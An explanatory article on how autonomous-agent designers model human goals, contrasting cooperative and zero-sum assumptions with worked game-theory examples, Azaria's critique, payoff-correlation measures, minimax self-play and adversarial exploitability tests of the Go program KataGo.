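# Cooperative and zero-sum modelling of human goals in autonomous agent design

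## The two assumptions and why designers make them

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective. Examples include driverless cars, chess programs and customer-service chatbots. How well these agents do depends partly on the choices of the people they deal with, so a designer needs some assumption about what those people are trying to achieve. Two common assumptions are cooperative modelling, in which people want exactly what the agent's objective rewards, and zero-sum modelling, in which they want exactly the opposite. The computer scientist Amos Azaria argued in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (2022) that both assumptions let designers ignore people's own goals, and that their agents perform worse as a result.

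### Agents, payoffs and games

Suppose a driverless car and a pedestrian reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. Economists also call it utility, and researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, call it reward. Getting across first is worth 2 to either party, waiting is worth 0, and a collision is worth −10 to each. A real collision would be far worse for the pedestrian than for the car, but equal numbers keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives the car's payoff first and the pedestrian's second.

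| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| Car waits | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

A policy is a rule for what a party does in each situation, such as "wait whenever someone is standing at the kerb", and it can involve chance. A game consists of the parties, their possible actions and the payoffs for every combination of actions. This technical sense of the word covers traffic and shopping as well as chess.

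A best response is the policy that earns a party the most against a given policy of the other. If the pedestrian is sure to wait, the car's best response is to go. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. The crossing has three equilibria. In the first, the car goes and the pedestrian waits, and in the second they swap roles. In the third, each goes with a probability of one in six and earns 0 on average.

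Write $u_A(a)$ for the agent's payoff and $u_H(a)$ for the human's when the two choose the combination of actions $a$. Game theorists sort games by how these two functions relate:

- In a common-payoff game, $u_H(a) = u_A(a)$ for every $a$. This is the "fully cooperative" assumption.
- In a zero-sum game, $u_H(a) = -u_A(a)$ for every $a$, so one party's gain is exactly the other's loss.
- In a general-sum game, the payoffs need satisfy neither equation.

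Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2006), in *Game Theory intro*, define pure competition slightly more loosely, as any two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same constant. In a zero-sum game, that constant is 0.

The crossing is a general-sum game. Both parties lose in a collision, so their goals are not completely opposed, but each would rather go first, so their goals are not identical either. Researchers often call such games mixed-motive.

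Either assumption would distort the pedestrian's payoffs. A designer who assumes common payoffs replaces them with the car's. The best outcome for "both" is then that the car goes and the pedestrian waits, so the car drives on and relies on the pedestrian to stop. A designer who assumes a zero-sum game gives the pedestrian the car's payoffs with the signs flipped, so the pedestrian supposedly gains 10 from being run over. The car's safest policy against such a person is to wait as long as anybody stands at the kerb.

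### Two readings of a shared goal

A designer can assume $u_H = u_A$ in two ways. The first is to fix the agent's objective and attribute it to the person, as in the car that expects pedestrians to give way. The second is to have the agent adopt the person's goal, so that $u_A$ is whatever $u_H$ turns out to be. An assistance game takes the second approach. The person and the agent receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is, so the agent has to infer it.

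Azaria argues that designers who assume people have the agent's own utility function end up ignoring those people. An agent that instead adopts the person's goal cannot ignore the person, because its own objective is incomplete without that goal.

It makes sense for an agent to take over the goal of its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that a principal and a successfully aligned agent have purely common interests. Developers have to achieve this shared goal and cannot assume it at the outset. The case is different for a counterparty, a person the agent deals with but does not act for. The car's passenger is a principal and the pedestrian is a counterparty. A shop's chatbot acts for the shop, so the customer is a counterparty too, however helpful the chatbot sounds.

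### Why the extremes are convenient

Both assumptions spare the designer the work of finding out $u_H$. Let $U_A(\pi_A, \pi_H)$ be the payoff the agent can expect when it follows the policy $\pi_A$ and the person follows $\pi_H$. Under common payoffs the design problem is

$$\max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_H} U_A(\pi_A, \pi_H)$$

and under zero-sum payoffs it is

$$\max_{\pi_A}\,\min_{\pi_H} U_A(\pi_A, \pi_H).$$

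The cooperative and zero-sum models both include only the agent's payoff. Shoham and Leyton-Brown likewise note that, in pure competition, it is enough to store one player's utility function.

Each problem also has a clear notion of a solution. The tutorial slides *Multiagent Learning I* compare the common-payoff problem to planning for a single decision-maker. Several joint plans may tie for best. The parties agree on which plans these are, but they need a convention, such as driving on the left, to choose the same one. However, the formula also maximises over $\pi_H$, and the designer does not control what the person does.

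In a two-player zero-sum game, the solution guarantees the agent a certain payoff whatever the other party does, and all solutions share the same value. Dafoe and colleagues add that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds a solution in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the game. They suggest this tractability may explain why zero-sum games have attracted so much research.

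General-sum games lack these advantages. The three equilibria at the crossing give the car payoffs of 2, 0 and 0, and the pedestrian 0, 2 and 0. Each is stable once both parties have settled on it, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one the car should play for. If each party plays for the equilibrium in which it goes first, they collide.

The same difficulty appears when agents learn. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the usual formalism treated other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. His own first step beyond it covered exactly two agents with diametrically opposed goals. It built on Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a running estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total payoff that follows from the actions $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

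$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')]$$

Here $R$ is the payoff just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The other party's goals matter only through $V(s')$, the value of being in the next situation. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned the two extremes into two rules for computing it:

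$$\text{Friend: } V(s) = \max_{a_A,\,a_H} Q(s, a_A, a_H)$$

$$\text{Foe: } V(s) = \max_{\pi_A}\,\min_{a_H} \sum_{a_A} \pi_A(a_A)\, Q(s, a_A, a_H)$$

At the crossing, the Friend rule gives the car a value of 2 and the Foe rule gives it 0, and neither uses the pedestrian's payoffs. Nash-Q, Hu and Wellman's algorithm for general-sum games, sets $V$ to the agent's payoff in an equilibrium, so it needs estimates for both parties and a way to choose among equilibria.

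Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed this work and judged the results unproblematic for zero-sum and common-payoff games but awkward for other games. For zero-sum games, researchers had proved that Littman's method reaches an equilibrium in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself. The corresponding proof for Nash-Q held only under conditions that rarely occur outside zero-sum and common-payoff games. Hu and Wellman's own tests, in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, are consistent with this. Learning always converged in a grid game with one equilibrium solution but sometimes failed to converge in one with three. Even so, agents were more likely to find a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent learning.

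### Azaria's argument

Researchers had recognised the limits of the two extremes long before 2022. Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that work on cooperation should include mixed motives. Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, in its section *Multiagent Framework*, places most interactions between full cooperation and full competition. It gives the example of two neighbouring shop owners, who both benefit from a clean street, compete for customers, and may not care about the details of each other's premises.

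Advocates of cooperative AI, a field that studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, make a related criticism of research priorities. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort multi-agent papers by type of game and then counted citations. Work on purely conflicting interests received roughly 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, against 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The sorting was rough, and the figures measure what researchers study, not what designers assume about users. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, still find that researchers cover mixed-motive benchmarks less systematically than cooperative and competitive ones. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) makes a similar criticism of cooperative settings, where a shared objective "removes the exact tension that makes cooperation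 a problem".

Azaria writes about agents that interact with people, who he notes are irrational by the standards of economic theory. Framing, emotion and weak self-control make their choices differ from those of a perfectly rational player, so game theory alone predicts them badly. But people still perform tasks to achieve goals, so he concludes that a model of their behaviour has to include those goals.

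He then argues that hardly any real interaction fits either extreme. Two people playing a board game usually both want to enjoy themselves, though the winner may enjoy it more. Even a pistol duel is not zero-sum, since either duellist may stay away, flee, surrender or shoot only to wound, and in those outcomes one duellist's gain does not exactly equal the other's loss. At the cooperative end, he considers a married couple. They share the goals of raising their children and living somewhere they like, but each also has goals, such as a career or a social life, that matter more to them than to their spouse.

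The board-game example is weaker than it looks, because whether a game is zero-sum depends on which payoffs the designer has to model. If a chess program only has to win, the opponent's enjoyment doesn't affect which move is best. It matters if the program is supposed to keep the opponent coming back. Azaria's commercial examples are stronger because the difference in goals changes what the agent does. A website's chatbot helps the visitor but is there to sell, a navigation app may send drivers through particular places to collect information, and a home assistant may encourage its owner to sign up for a product.

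Designers who accept that a game fits neither extreme commonly turn to a fixed human model, which predicts what a person will do and is usually learned from recorded behaviour. A planner then picks the actions that score best against those predictions. Such a model can leave out the person's goals just as thoroughly. In Azaria's example, a car may predict where a pedestrian will walk without considering whether she is hurrying to catch a bus. Azaria also describes model-free reinforcement learning, which skips the human model and learns directly which actions work best in which situations. It could in theory learn how people adapt, but it needs so much interaction that developers usually run it in simulation. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) cites Azaria for the view that existing models generally assume one of the two extremes. That is a little stronger than his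 text, given the other approaches he describes.

Azaria argues that leaving goals out has four drawbacks. His paper is a call for research and reports no experiments of its own, so all four claims still need evidence.

Azaria expects the agents to be selfish, because an agent cannot give weight to goals that its design does not represent. That is close to true by definition, but representing a person's goals does not by itself make an agent considerate. A chatbot with an excellent model of what a customer wants could use it to exploit her. Consideration also depends on the agent's objective, and one of Azaria's remedies is an objective that combines both parties' payoffs.

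He also expects them to generalise badly. A model that fits people pursuing one goal gives little guidance once they pursue another. For example, a car that has learned from people strolling in a park has no basis for predicting how commuters will move when they are late for a train.

Azaria reasons that a designer who ignores goals also needs more examples of behaviour, which are expensive to collect. Developers often gather these examples before the agent is finished, so the records contain few of the situations that the agent will meet. But learning about goals takes data too. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers payoffs from observed actions, uses the same records, and Azaria concedes that a human model built this way still rests on actions alone. He would rather supplement it by asking people why they acted as they did.

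The last claim is that these agents misjudge people who adapt to them. People behave strategically when they choose actions or statements to influence what the agent will do. Records from before the agent's arrival cannot contain strategic behaviour directed at it, so the planner may predict a better result than it gets, an error Azaria calls overestimation bias. He imagines a car that stops on a highway whenever it predicts that someone is about to cross. Once people learn this, some may start crossing highways on foot, and children with no intention of crossing may make the car stop for fun.

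## Finding out how a person's goals relate to the agent's

A designer can check whether either extreme fits before building anything. The check has five steps:

1. List the people whom the agent's actions affect, and note whether each is a principal or a counterparty.
2. List the outcomes that the agent and each person can bring about between them.
3. Write down what each outcome is worth to the agent and to the person.
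4. Compare the two rankings of the outcomes. Identical rankings point to a common-payoff game and reversed rankings to a zero-sum game.
5. Measure the correlation between the payoffs, as a rough guide to where a mixed case lies between the extremes.

### People and situations

One system usually faces several relations at once. A driverless car deals with at least these three people:

| Person | Role | Shared with the car | In conflict with the car |
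|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Principal | A safe, quick trip | Little, unless the car's maker has aims of its own |
| Pedestrian | Counterparty | Avoiding a collision | Who crosses first |
| Another driver | Counterparty | Avoiding a collision | Who takes a gap in traffic |

The relations also affect one another. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes a car whose objective includes a penalty for inconveniencing other drivers. Designers might increase that penalty when the car has no passengers, since courtesy then delays no principal.

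How a person's goals relate to the agent's can change from one situation to the next. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) therefore score conflict separately for each issue. For each pair of parties, they multiply the probability that the two goals are incompatible by the geometric mean of the importance each party attaches to the issue. They then average these products over the pairs.

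Kierans and colleagues give the example of a shopping app with three parties: a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. When the customer orders groceries, all three parties' goals are mostly met, and the conflict score is 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rises to 0.42 when the app steers her towards clearance goods late at night, because she wants to avoid impulse buying. The researchers chose the inputs themselves, so the scores are only illustrative. The retailer and its own system also conflict somewhat, because the retailer wants to clear its stock while the system maximises the value of each order. Designers should therefore also compare the agent's objective with its principal's goals.

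Averaging over issues can hide a serious conflict. Kierans and colleagues also modelled a car and a pedestrian across eight kinds of traffic event, such as collisions and red-light violations. The overall score was almost always low, even when they assumed complete conflict on every issue, because most issues carried little weight. A score of 0 on their scale is also ambiguous, since it can mean that two parties share a goal or that one of them has no stake in the matter.

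*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (2022) describes how the effects of aggressive driving depend on the situation. At a stop sign, one aggressive driver disrupts the order of passing and makes a crash more likely. In a lane change, aggression also adds risk but saves the time spent yielding. In other cases, aggression reduces risk because the drivers settle who goes first sooner than two polite drivers could.

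### Comparing the payoffs

Suppose the agent is driving a car and meets a human driver on a road too narrow for both. Each can yield by pulling over, or push on. If both push on, neither gets through. The table gives the agent's payoff first.

| | Person yields | Person pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Agent pushes | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

These numbers come from an experiment by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*. Game theorists call this kind of standoff Chicken.

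The four outcomes make six pairs to compare. Both parties prefer every other outcome to a deadlock, so they agree on three pairs. They disagree on the other three, all of which concern who gives way. The game has mixed motives because the two rankings are neither identical nor reversed.

Identical rankings of outcomes don't show that a person and an agent have the same goals, because the two may still disagree about risk. Suppose a car and its passenger both prefer arriving early to arriving late, and arriving late to crashing. The car's payoffs are 10, 0 and −100, and the passenger's are 10, 0 and −10,000. A shortcut gets them there early but carries a 1 in 200 chance of a crash. Its expected payoff is about 9 for the car and −40 for the passenger, so the car would take it and the passenger would refuse.

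The correlation takes the sizes of the payoffs into account as well as their order. With $\bar u_A$ and $\bar u_H$ as the two parties' average payoffs over all outcomes, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_a (u_A(a)-\bar u_A)(u_H(a)-\bar u_H)}{\sqrt{\sum_a (u_A(a)-\bar u_A)^2 \; \sum_a (u_H(a)-\bar u_H)^2}}$$

A correlation of +1 between the person's and the agent's payoffs means that they are identical apart from their scale and starting point, and −1 means that they are exactly opposed, again apart from scale and starting point. *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021) used the correlation between players' final scores to decide how much weight an agent should give to the person's payoff.

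On the narrow road, $\rho$ is −0.02. A value near 0 can mean that the payoffs have nothing to do with each other, or that strong agreement and strong conflict cancel out. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a way to tell these cases apart. They split any two-player game into a common-payoff part and a zero-sum part:

$$(u_A, u_H) = \left(\frac{u_A+u_H}{2}, \frac{u_A+u_H}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{u_A-u_H}{2}, \frac{u_H-u_A}{2}\right)$$

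The common part of the narrow-road game is worth 70 to each driver if both yield, 60 if only one yields and 0 if neither does. The zero-sum part moves 40 points from a driver who yields to one who pushes, and is 0 if both do the same. The drivers therefore have a strong shared interest in avoiding deadlock and a strong conflict over who gives way. The split only makes sense if both parties' payoffs are in the same unit, and Kalai and Kalai use money. A common unit isn't necessary for the correlation, because multiplying one party's payoffs by a positive number leaves it unchanged.

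However, this formula counts every outcome equally, including those that both parties will try hard to avoid. In the pedestrian crossing game, the correlation is 0.95, almost that of a common-payoff game, but only because the collision is so bad for both. Without the collision, the correlation is −0.5. Removing the deadlock from the narrow-road game moves its correlation from −0.02 to −0.96. A designer should calculate the correlation with and without the disasters. Very large losses can also hide disagreement about risk. For example, the car and passenger who disagree about the shortcut have a correlation above 0.99.

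The online discussion *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form* contains another objection, that correlation is symmetric, whereas one party may care about the other without being cared about in return. One proposal instead compares what a person's action gives the agent with the best and worst she could have given it. By that measure, a driver who yields is fully aligned with the car, whatever her reason. The measure describes her behaviour, but a designer who wants to predict what she will do next also needs to know her goals.

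### What the agent does under each assumption

Let $q$ be the probability that the person yields. The agent's expected payoffs are

$$\text{yield: } 70q + 20(1-q) = 20 + 50q \qquad\qquad \text{push: } 100q$$

They are equal at $q = 0.4$, so pushing pays better whenever people yield more than 40% of the time.

Suppose a designer assumes that the person shares the agent's payoffs. The best joint plan by those payoffs is worth 100, and in it the agent pushes and the person pulls over. The agent therefore pushes and relies on her to do her part, but her real payoff in that plan is 20.

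If the agent instead adopts the person's payoffs as its own, its best plan is to yield while she pushes. She then gets 100, and the agent gets 20 by its original payoffs.

In the zero-sum model, the person would push no matter what the agent did, even if that caused a deadlock, because a deadlock is the agent's worst outcome. Yielding guarantees the agent a payoff of 20 and pushing guarantees it only 0, so it yields. Randomising doesn't help, since an agent that yields with probability $p$ is guaranteed an expected payoff of only $20p$.

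The true payoffs give three equilibria, as at the pedestrian crossing. In the two pure equilibria, which involve no randomness, one party pushes and the other yields. In the mixed equilibrium, each party yields 40% of the time and earns 40 on average. Each would earn 70 if both yielded, but either could then earn 100 by pushing.

The remaining option is a fixed human model. When Karpus and colleagues had people play this game against an AI agent, 56 out of 100 yielded. Against a population like that, pushing earns 56 on average and yielding earns 48, so a planner would push. With only 100 players, the true yielding rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 66%, but pushing is better across that range.

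The next table compares the payoff in each plan with the average results if 56% of people yield.

| Assumption | Agent's choice | Agent's payoff in the plan | Agent's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person shares the agent's payoffs | Push | 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Agent takes over the person's payoffs | Yield | 20 | 48 | 83 |
| Person opposes the agent | Yield | At least 20 | 48 | 83 |
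| True payoffs, mixed equilibrium | Yield 40% of the time | 40 | 53 | 40 |
| Fixed model in which 56% yield | Push | 56 | 56 | 11 |

The "cooperative" assumption can thus make an agent aggressive, and the "adversarial" assumption can make it timid. The fixed model also makes it aggressive. By pushing instead of yielding, the agent gains 8 points on average while the person loses 72, and 44% of the meetings end in deadlock. This calculation assumes that people keep yielding at the same rate once they know the agent always pushes.

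Driverless cars can be too cautious even without an explicit zero-sum model of people. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* describes a similar narrow road with gravel on either side, where a car that always keeps a safe distance ends up on the gravel if the human driver refuses to slow down. According to *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), driverless cars typically treat people as obstacles to avoid, so they may never merge onto a highway or may get stuck at a four-way stop.

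Designers can also expect too much goodwill. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) presents a planner for an autonomous car that needs to change lanes. The planner assumes that the human driver's reward includes both cars' goals. This is a weaker assumption than giving her the same payoffs as the autonomous car, but the planner still predicts that she will help with the merge, and a driver in a hurry may not.

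### Where the payoffs come from

Karpus and colleagues could set the points in their game, but on a real road the designer has to estimate what each outcome is worth to the other driver.

The most common starting point is recorded behaviour, which inverse reinforcement learning relies on. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out that these methods assume the person is maximising some payoff. Unlike a simple count of actions, an estimate of that payoff can also predict behaviour in new situations.

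But people often fail to maximise their payoffs. Shapira and Azaria put players on a small grid version of the narrow road. Players gained 30 points for reaching the other side, and lost 1 point per step and 100 for a collision. In the equilibria they derived, one player keeps advancing and the other moves aside in time. Some people played this way, but many did not. An algorithm that treated every move as a best response could therefore infer payoffs different from the ones the experimenters had set.

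The same action can also have several explanations. A driver who cares only about the points in the narrow-road game will yield if she thinks the agent is more than 60% likely to push. Another driver may expect the agent to yield and still yield herself, because she would feel guilty about taking advantage. She gets 70 points when both yield and 30 more if she pushes past a car that yields, so she will yield if her guilt outweighs the extra 30. Karpus and colleagues found that people felt guilty about exploiting other people but not about exploiting AI agents. Payoffs inferred from ordinary traffic may therefore be wrong for encounters with driverless cars.

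Albrecht and Stone add that the same action can suggest different intentions depending on whether the observer assumes common or conflicting goals. A designer's reasoning may therefore become circular. If they assume that everyone is cooperating when they interpret the records, they may find cooperative goals and then treat those as evidence for the assumption.

People can often tell how agents' goals relate by watching them interact. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021), 12 people judged 72 videos of simulated agents whose interactions included cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange. The label they were most confident in matched the intended one 82% of the time. A computer model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 for cooperation and 0.84 for conflict, but only 0.64 for both competition and coercion. The viewers saw each whole interaction before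 labelling it, whereas an autonomous car on a narrow road has to decide during the encounter.

Watching what someone does is most useful when there is little other information about what they want. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) tested this in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, using a simulated fruit-gathering task. The agent and its partner each wanted only certain fruits, and some fruits took both of them to collect. The agent could also be given a noisy signal of its partner's goals. Adding a component that learned to predict the partner's actions raised the average score by 5.5% when the signal was fairly clear and by 142.6% when there was no signal. The partners were simple programs, however, and people's goals are harder to infer from their actions.

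A designer can also ask people questions. Azaria suggests surveying people and asking them to explain particular actions, which either the system or the user could select. An agent could learn which actions are worth asking about. He expects payoffs inferred from both actions and explanations to be more accurate than those inferred from actions alone. Asking suits principals and regular customers, who have time to answer, but a car can't question an oncoming driver. People may also give a tidier reason for an action than their real one.

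People could also state their preferences directly, but Azaria notes that it is hard to build an interface for expressing a complete payoff function. People may not fully know their own preferences or may want to keep them private, and some may misreport them to get better treatment. He also proposes that agents use general knowledge, for instance from the web, to work out why people usually do something. This can help with strangers, but a particular person's reasons may differ from the usual ones.

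### When an extreme is close enough

With estimates this rough, a designer can check whether the simplifying assumption changes what the agent does. This means solving the problem under that assumption, solving it again for a range of plausible payoffs, and comparing the agent's choices. If the choices are the same throughout, the assumption does no harm.

The correlation can't replace this test. In the Stag Hunt, another game from Karpus and colleagues' experiments, each player gets 100 if both cooperate. A player who doesn't cooperate always gets 50, and one who cooperates alone gets nothing. The correlation is only 0.5, but the common-payoff assumption leads to the plan that is best for both, and cooperating is the better choice on average if the other player cooperates more than half the time. At the pedestrian crossing, the correlation is 0.95, but the same assumption leads the car to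 go first when the pedestrian may also be about to go.

The zero-sum assumption fits a chess program whose only task is to win. It can also suit a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum and can give something up to get it. On the narrow road, the agent loses 8 points on average by yielding if 56% of people yield, but 25 points if 90% do.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues show that an agent can try to cooperate too often or too rarely. In another of their tasks, the agent could earn 1 point by meeting its partner in a corner that both wanted, or 0.2 by going to the centre alone. When the two had no corner in common, an agent trained with a general-purpose learning algorithm still usually headed for a corner, and chose the centre less than 30% of the time. When the agent and its partner did share a goal, all the trained agents cooperated too little.

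After deployment, designers should compare the model's predictions with what people do. On the narrow road, a person who shared the agent's payoffs would always yield to an agent that pushes, and a person with opposed payoffs would always push. If 56% of people yield, the first prediction is wrong 44% of the time and the second 56% of the time. The agent's payoff alone may reveal only one of these errors. An agent whose model predicts a payoff of 100 is clearly falling short if it earns 56, but one whose model guarantees at least 20 appears to be doing well if it earns 48.

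## Building an agent for opposed goals

The zero-sum assumption fits a penalty kick well, since the goalkeeper wants to stop the ball and the striker wants to score. Suppose a robot goalkeeper has to dive before it can tell where the ball is going. The striker can shoot to the robot's left, to its right, or weakly down the middle. The robot's payoff is its percentage chance of saving the shot, and the striker's payoff is the negative of that number.

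| | Shot to the left | Shot to the right | Weak shot to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dives left | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Robot dives right | 0 | 30 | 40 |

### The minimax theorem

A robot that always dives to the same side can guarantee no saves, because a striker who knows this will shoot to the other side and score every time. It does better by choosing a side at random. If it dives left with probability $p$, it saves $60p$ percent of shots to the left, $30(1-p)$ percent of shots to the right and 40% of weak shots. The lowest of these three rates is highest when $60p = 30(1-p)$, which gives $p = 1/3$. The robot then saves 20% of shots to either side, and no striker can reduce its average save rate below 20%.

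The striker can do the same calculation. If she shoots left a third of the time and right otherwise, the robot saves 20% of her shots whichever way it dives. So the most that the robot can guarantee itself is also the least to which the striker can hold it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\,\min_{\pi_H} U_A(\pi_A, \pi_H) = \min_{\pi_H}\,\max_{\pi_A} U_A(\pi_A, \pi_H) = v$$

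The number $v$ is the value of the game, and a policy that guarantees it is a minimax policy. The theorem depends on allowing random policies. Without them, the robot could guarantee only 0, and the striker could hold the robot to 30 at best, by always shooting right.

Let $\pi_A^*$ be a minimax policy for the agent. Then, for every policy $\pi_H$ that a person might follow,

$$U_A(\pi_A^*, \pi_H) \;\ge\; \min_{\pi'_H} U_A(\pi_A^*, \pi'_H) = v.$$

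The inequality follows from the definition of a minimum, so it holds against experts, beginners and strikers who have read the robot's program. A striker may know that the robot dives left a third of the time and still gain nothing from it if she can't predict each dive.

A person's mistakes can therefore raise the agent's expected payoff above $v$ but never lower it below $v$. If 30% of a striker's shots are weak ones down the middle and the rest go to the sides, the robot saves 26% instead of 20%. Some mistakes make no difference, such as always shooting left, which makes the striker predictable but still lets the minimax robot save only 20% of her shots.

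### Learning the policy through self-play

A computer can solve the penalty game directly with linear programming, but Go is far too large for that. It has about $10^{172}$ possible states, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023).

Self-play approximates a solution by trial and error. The agent plays against a copy of itself, learns to beat it, and then plays against the improved version. If the agent reaches a policy it can't improve on against its copy, that policy is a best response to itself, so the two copies are in equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy is a minimax policy.

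The two sides' policies don't always settle. In the penalty game, the striker learns to shoot right against a robot that dives left. The robot then learns to dive right, the striker learns to shoot left, and the cycle starts again. Fictitious self-play, one of the methods compared in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead trains each side against the average of its opponent's past policies. In the penalty game, these averages approach the one-third mixtures calculated above.

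Whether plain self-play cycles through strategies depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) describes a method that pulls the agent's policy towards a running average of its earlier ones. In a small shogi variant on a 3-by-4 board, where play did not cycle, the method weakened the agent. Plain self-play did best there, and a freshly trained opponent beat the resulting agent only 25% of the time.

Go programs combine self-play with search. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues studied it, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search uses the network to explore continuations, and training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search chose and the results of the games. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

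Agents trained this way need no human partners because the minimax guarantee doesn't depend on how people play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit self-play with successes in chess, Go and poker without human data. They contrast these games with ones that involve cooperation, where an agent must also fit in with people's conventions.

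Wang and colleagues report that ELF OpenGo, another program trained through self-play, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo later beat ELF OpenGo. In poker, players hide their cards, so a good policy has to bluff at the right rate. Counterfactual regret minimisation improves a policy through self-play, shifting it towards the choices that would have won more. A program built on this method beat professionals at two-player poker.

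KataGo's lead over people has limits, however. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) adds that KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

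### When the guarantee applies

The guarantee that self-play aims for requires two sides. With three or more players, two can team up against the agent, and an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees it a minimum result. A team game can still count as two-sided, and Bakhtin and colleagues treat the video game Dota 2 as a two-player game because teammates share all their information. They also mention an agent that was superhuman in a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy but played poorly with others in the full seven-player game.

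The payoffs also have to be fully opposed. A minimax policy guarantees its minimum whatever the person's goals are, because the inequality above doesn't include the person's payoffs. But when goals partly agree, that minimum may be far below what the two could achieve together. On the narrow road, the minimum is 20, whereas each driver would get 70 if both yielded.

Self-play may not even find this minimum in such a game. In one equilibrium on the narrow road, the agent pushes and its partner yields. An agent that learned to push in self-play would get 0 against a person who also pushed, 20 less than it could have guaranteed.

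The third condition is that the policy is close enough to the solution. A winning record can't establish this, because an agent may beat every opponent it has met and still lose to one that plays in an unfamiliar way.

### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain beyond the value of the game. Since the opponent's gain is the agent's loss, the exploitability of a policy $\pi_A$ is

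$$\varepsilon(\pi_A) = v - \min_{\pi_H} U_A(\pi_A, \pi_H).$$

A minimax policy has an exploitability of 0. If the robot goalkeeper dives left half the time, it saves 30% of shots to the left but only 15% of shots to the right. A striker who notices will shoot right, so the robot saves 5 percentage points less than the 20% that minimax guarantees, and its exploitability is 5 points. For a robot that always dives left, it is 20. An agent with exploitability $\varepsilon$ still guarantees $v - \varepsilon$, so a small error lowers its guaranteed result only slightly.

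In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response exactly. *EMAgnet* (2026) does this for three games, including a miniature form of poker called Kuhn poker. All the self-play methods it compares reach low exploitability in these games. In a large game, researchers freeze the agent's policy and train a new opponent against it. Because the agent no longer learns, the opponent can concentrate on its weaknesses.

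*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied this test to Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained against an early version won about 1 unit per round. Against versions trained through much more self-play, they won only about 0.25 units.

Such a test can prove that an agent is exploitable but not that it is safe, because the trained opponent may fall short of the best response. The opponent's gain is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method that searches for situations in which the agent fails, without training an opponent.

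The test is also misleading when payoffs are not opposed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which an adversary's only aim was to reduce the other agent's score. The adversary learned to collect no coins, and every agent paired with it scored 0, so the test could not distinguish good agents from bad ones. Adversaries that still had to act rationally found real weaknesses.

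### The Go experiments

Wang and colleagues used a trained opponent to test KataGo, which they chose because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is a zero-sum game, and KataGo had learned it by playing against itself, using computing power equivalent to over 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. It could query the network but not see its weights. It started with no knowledge of Go and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

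A game of Go ends when both players pass consecutively, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the rules it had trained on. The adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

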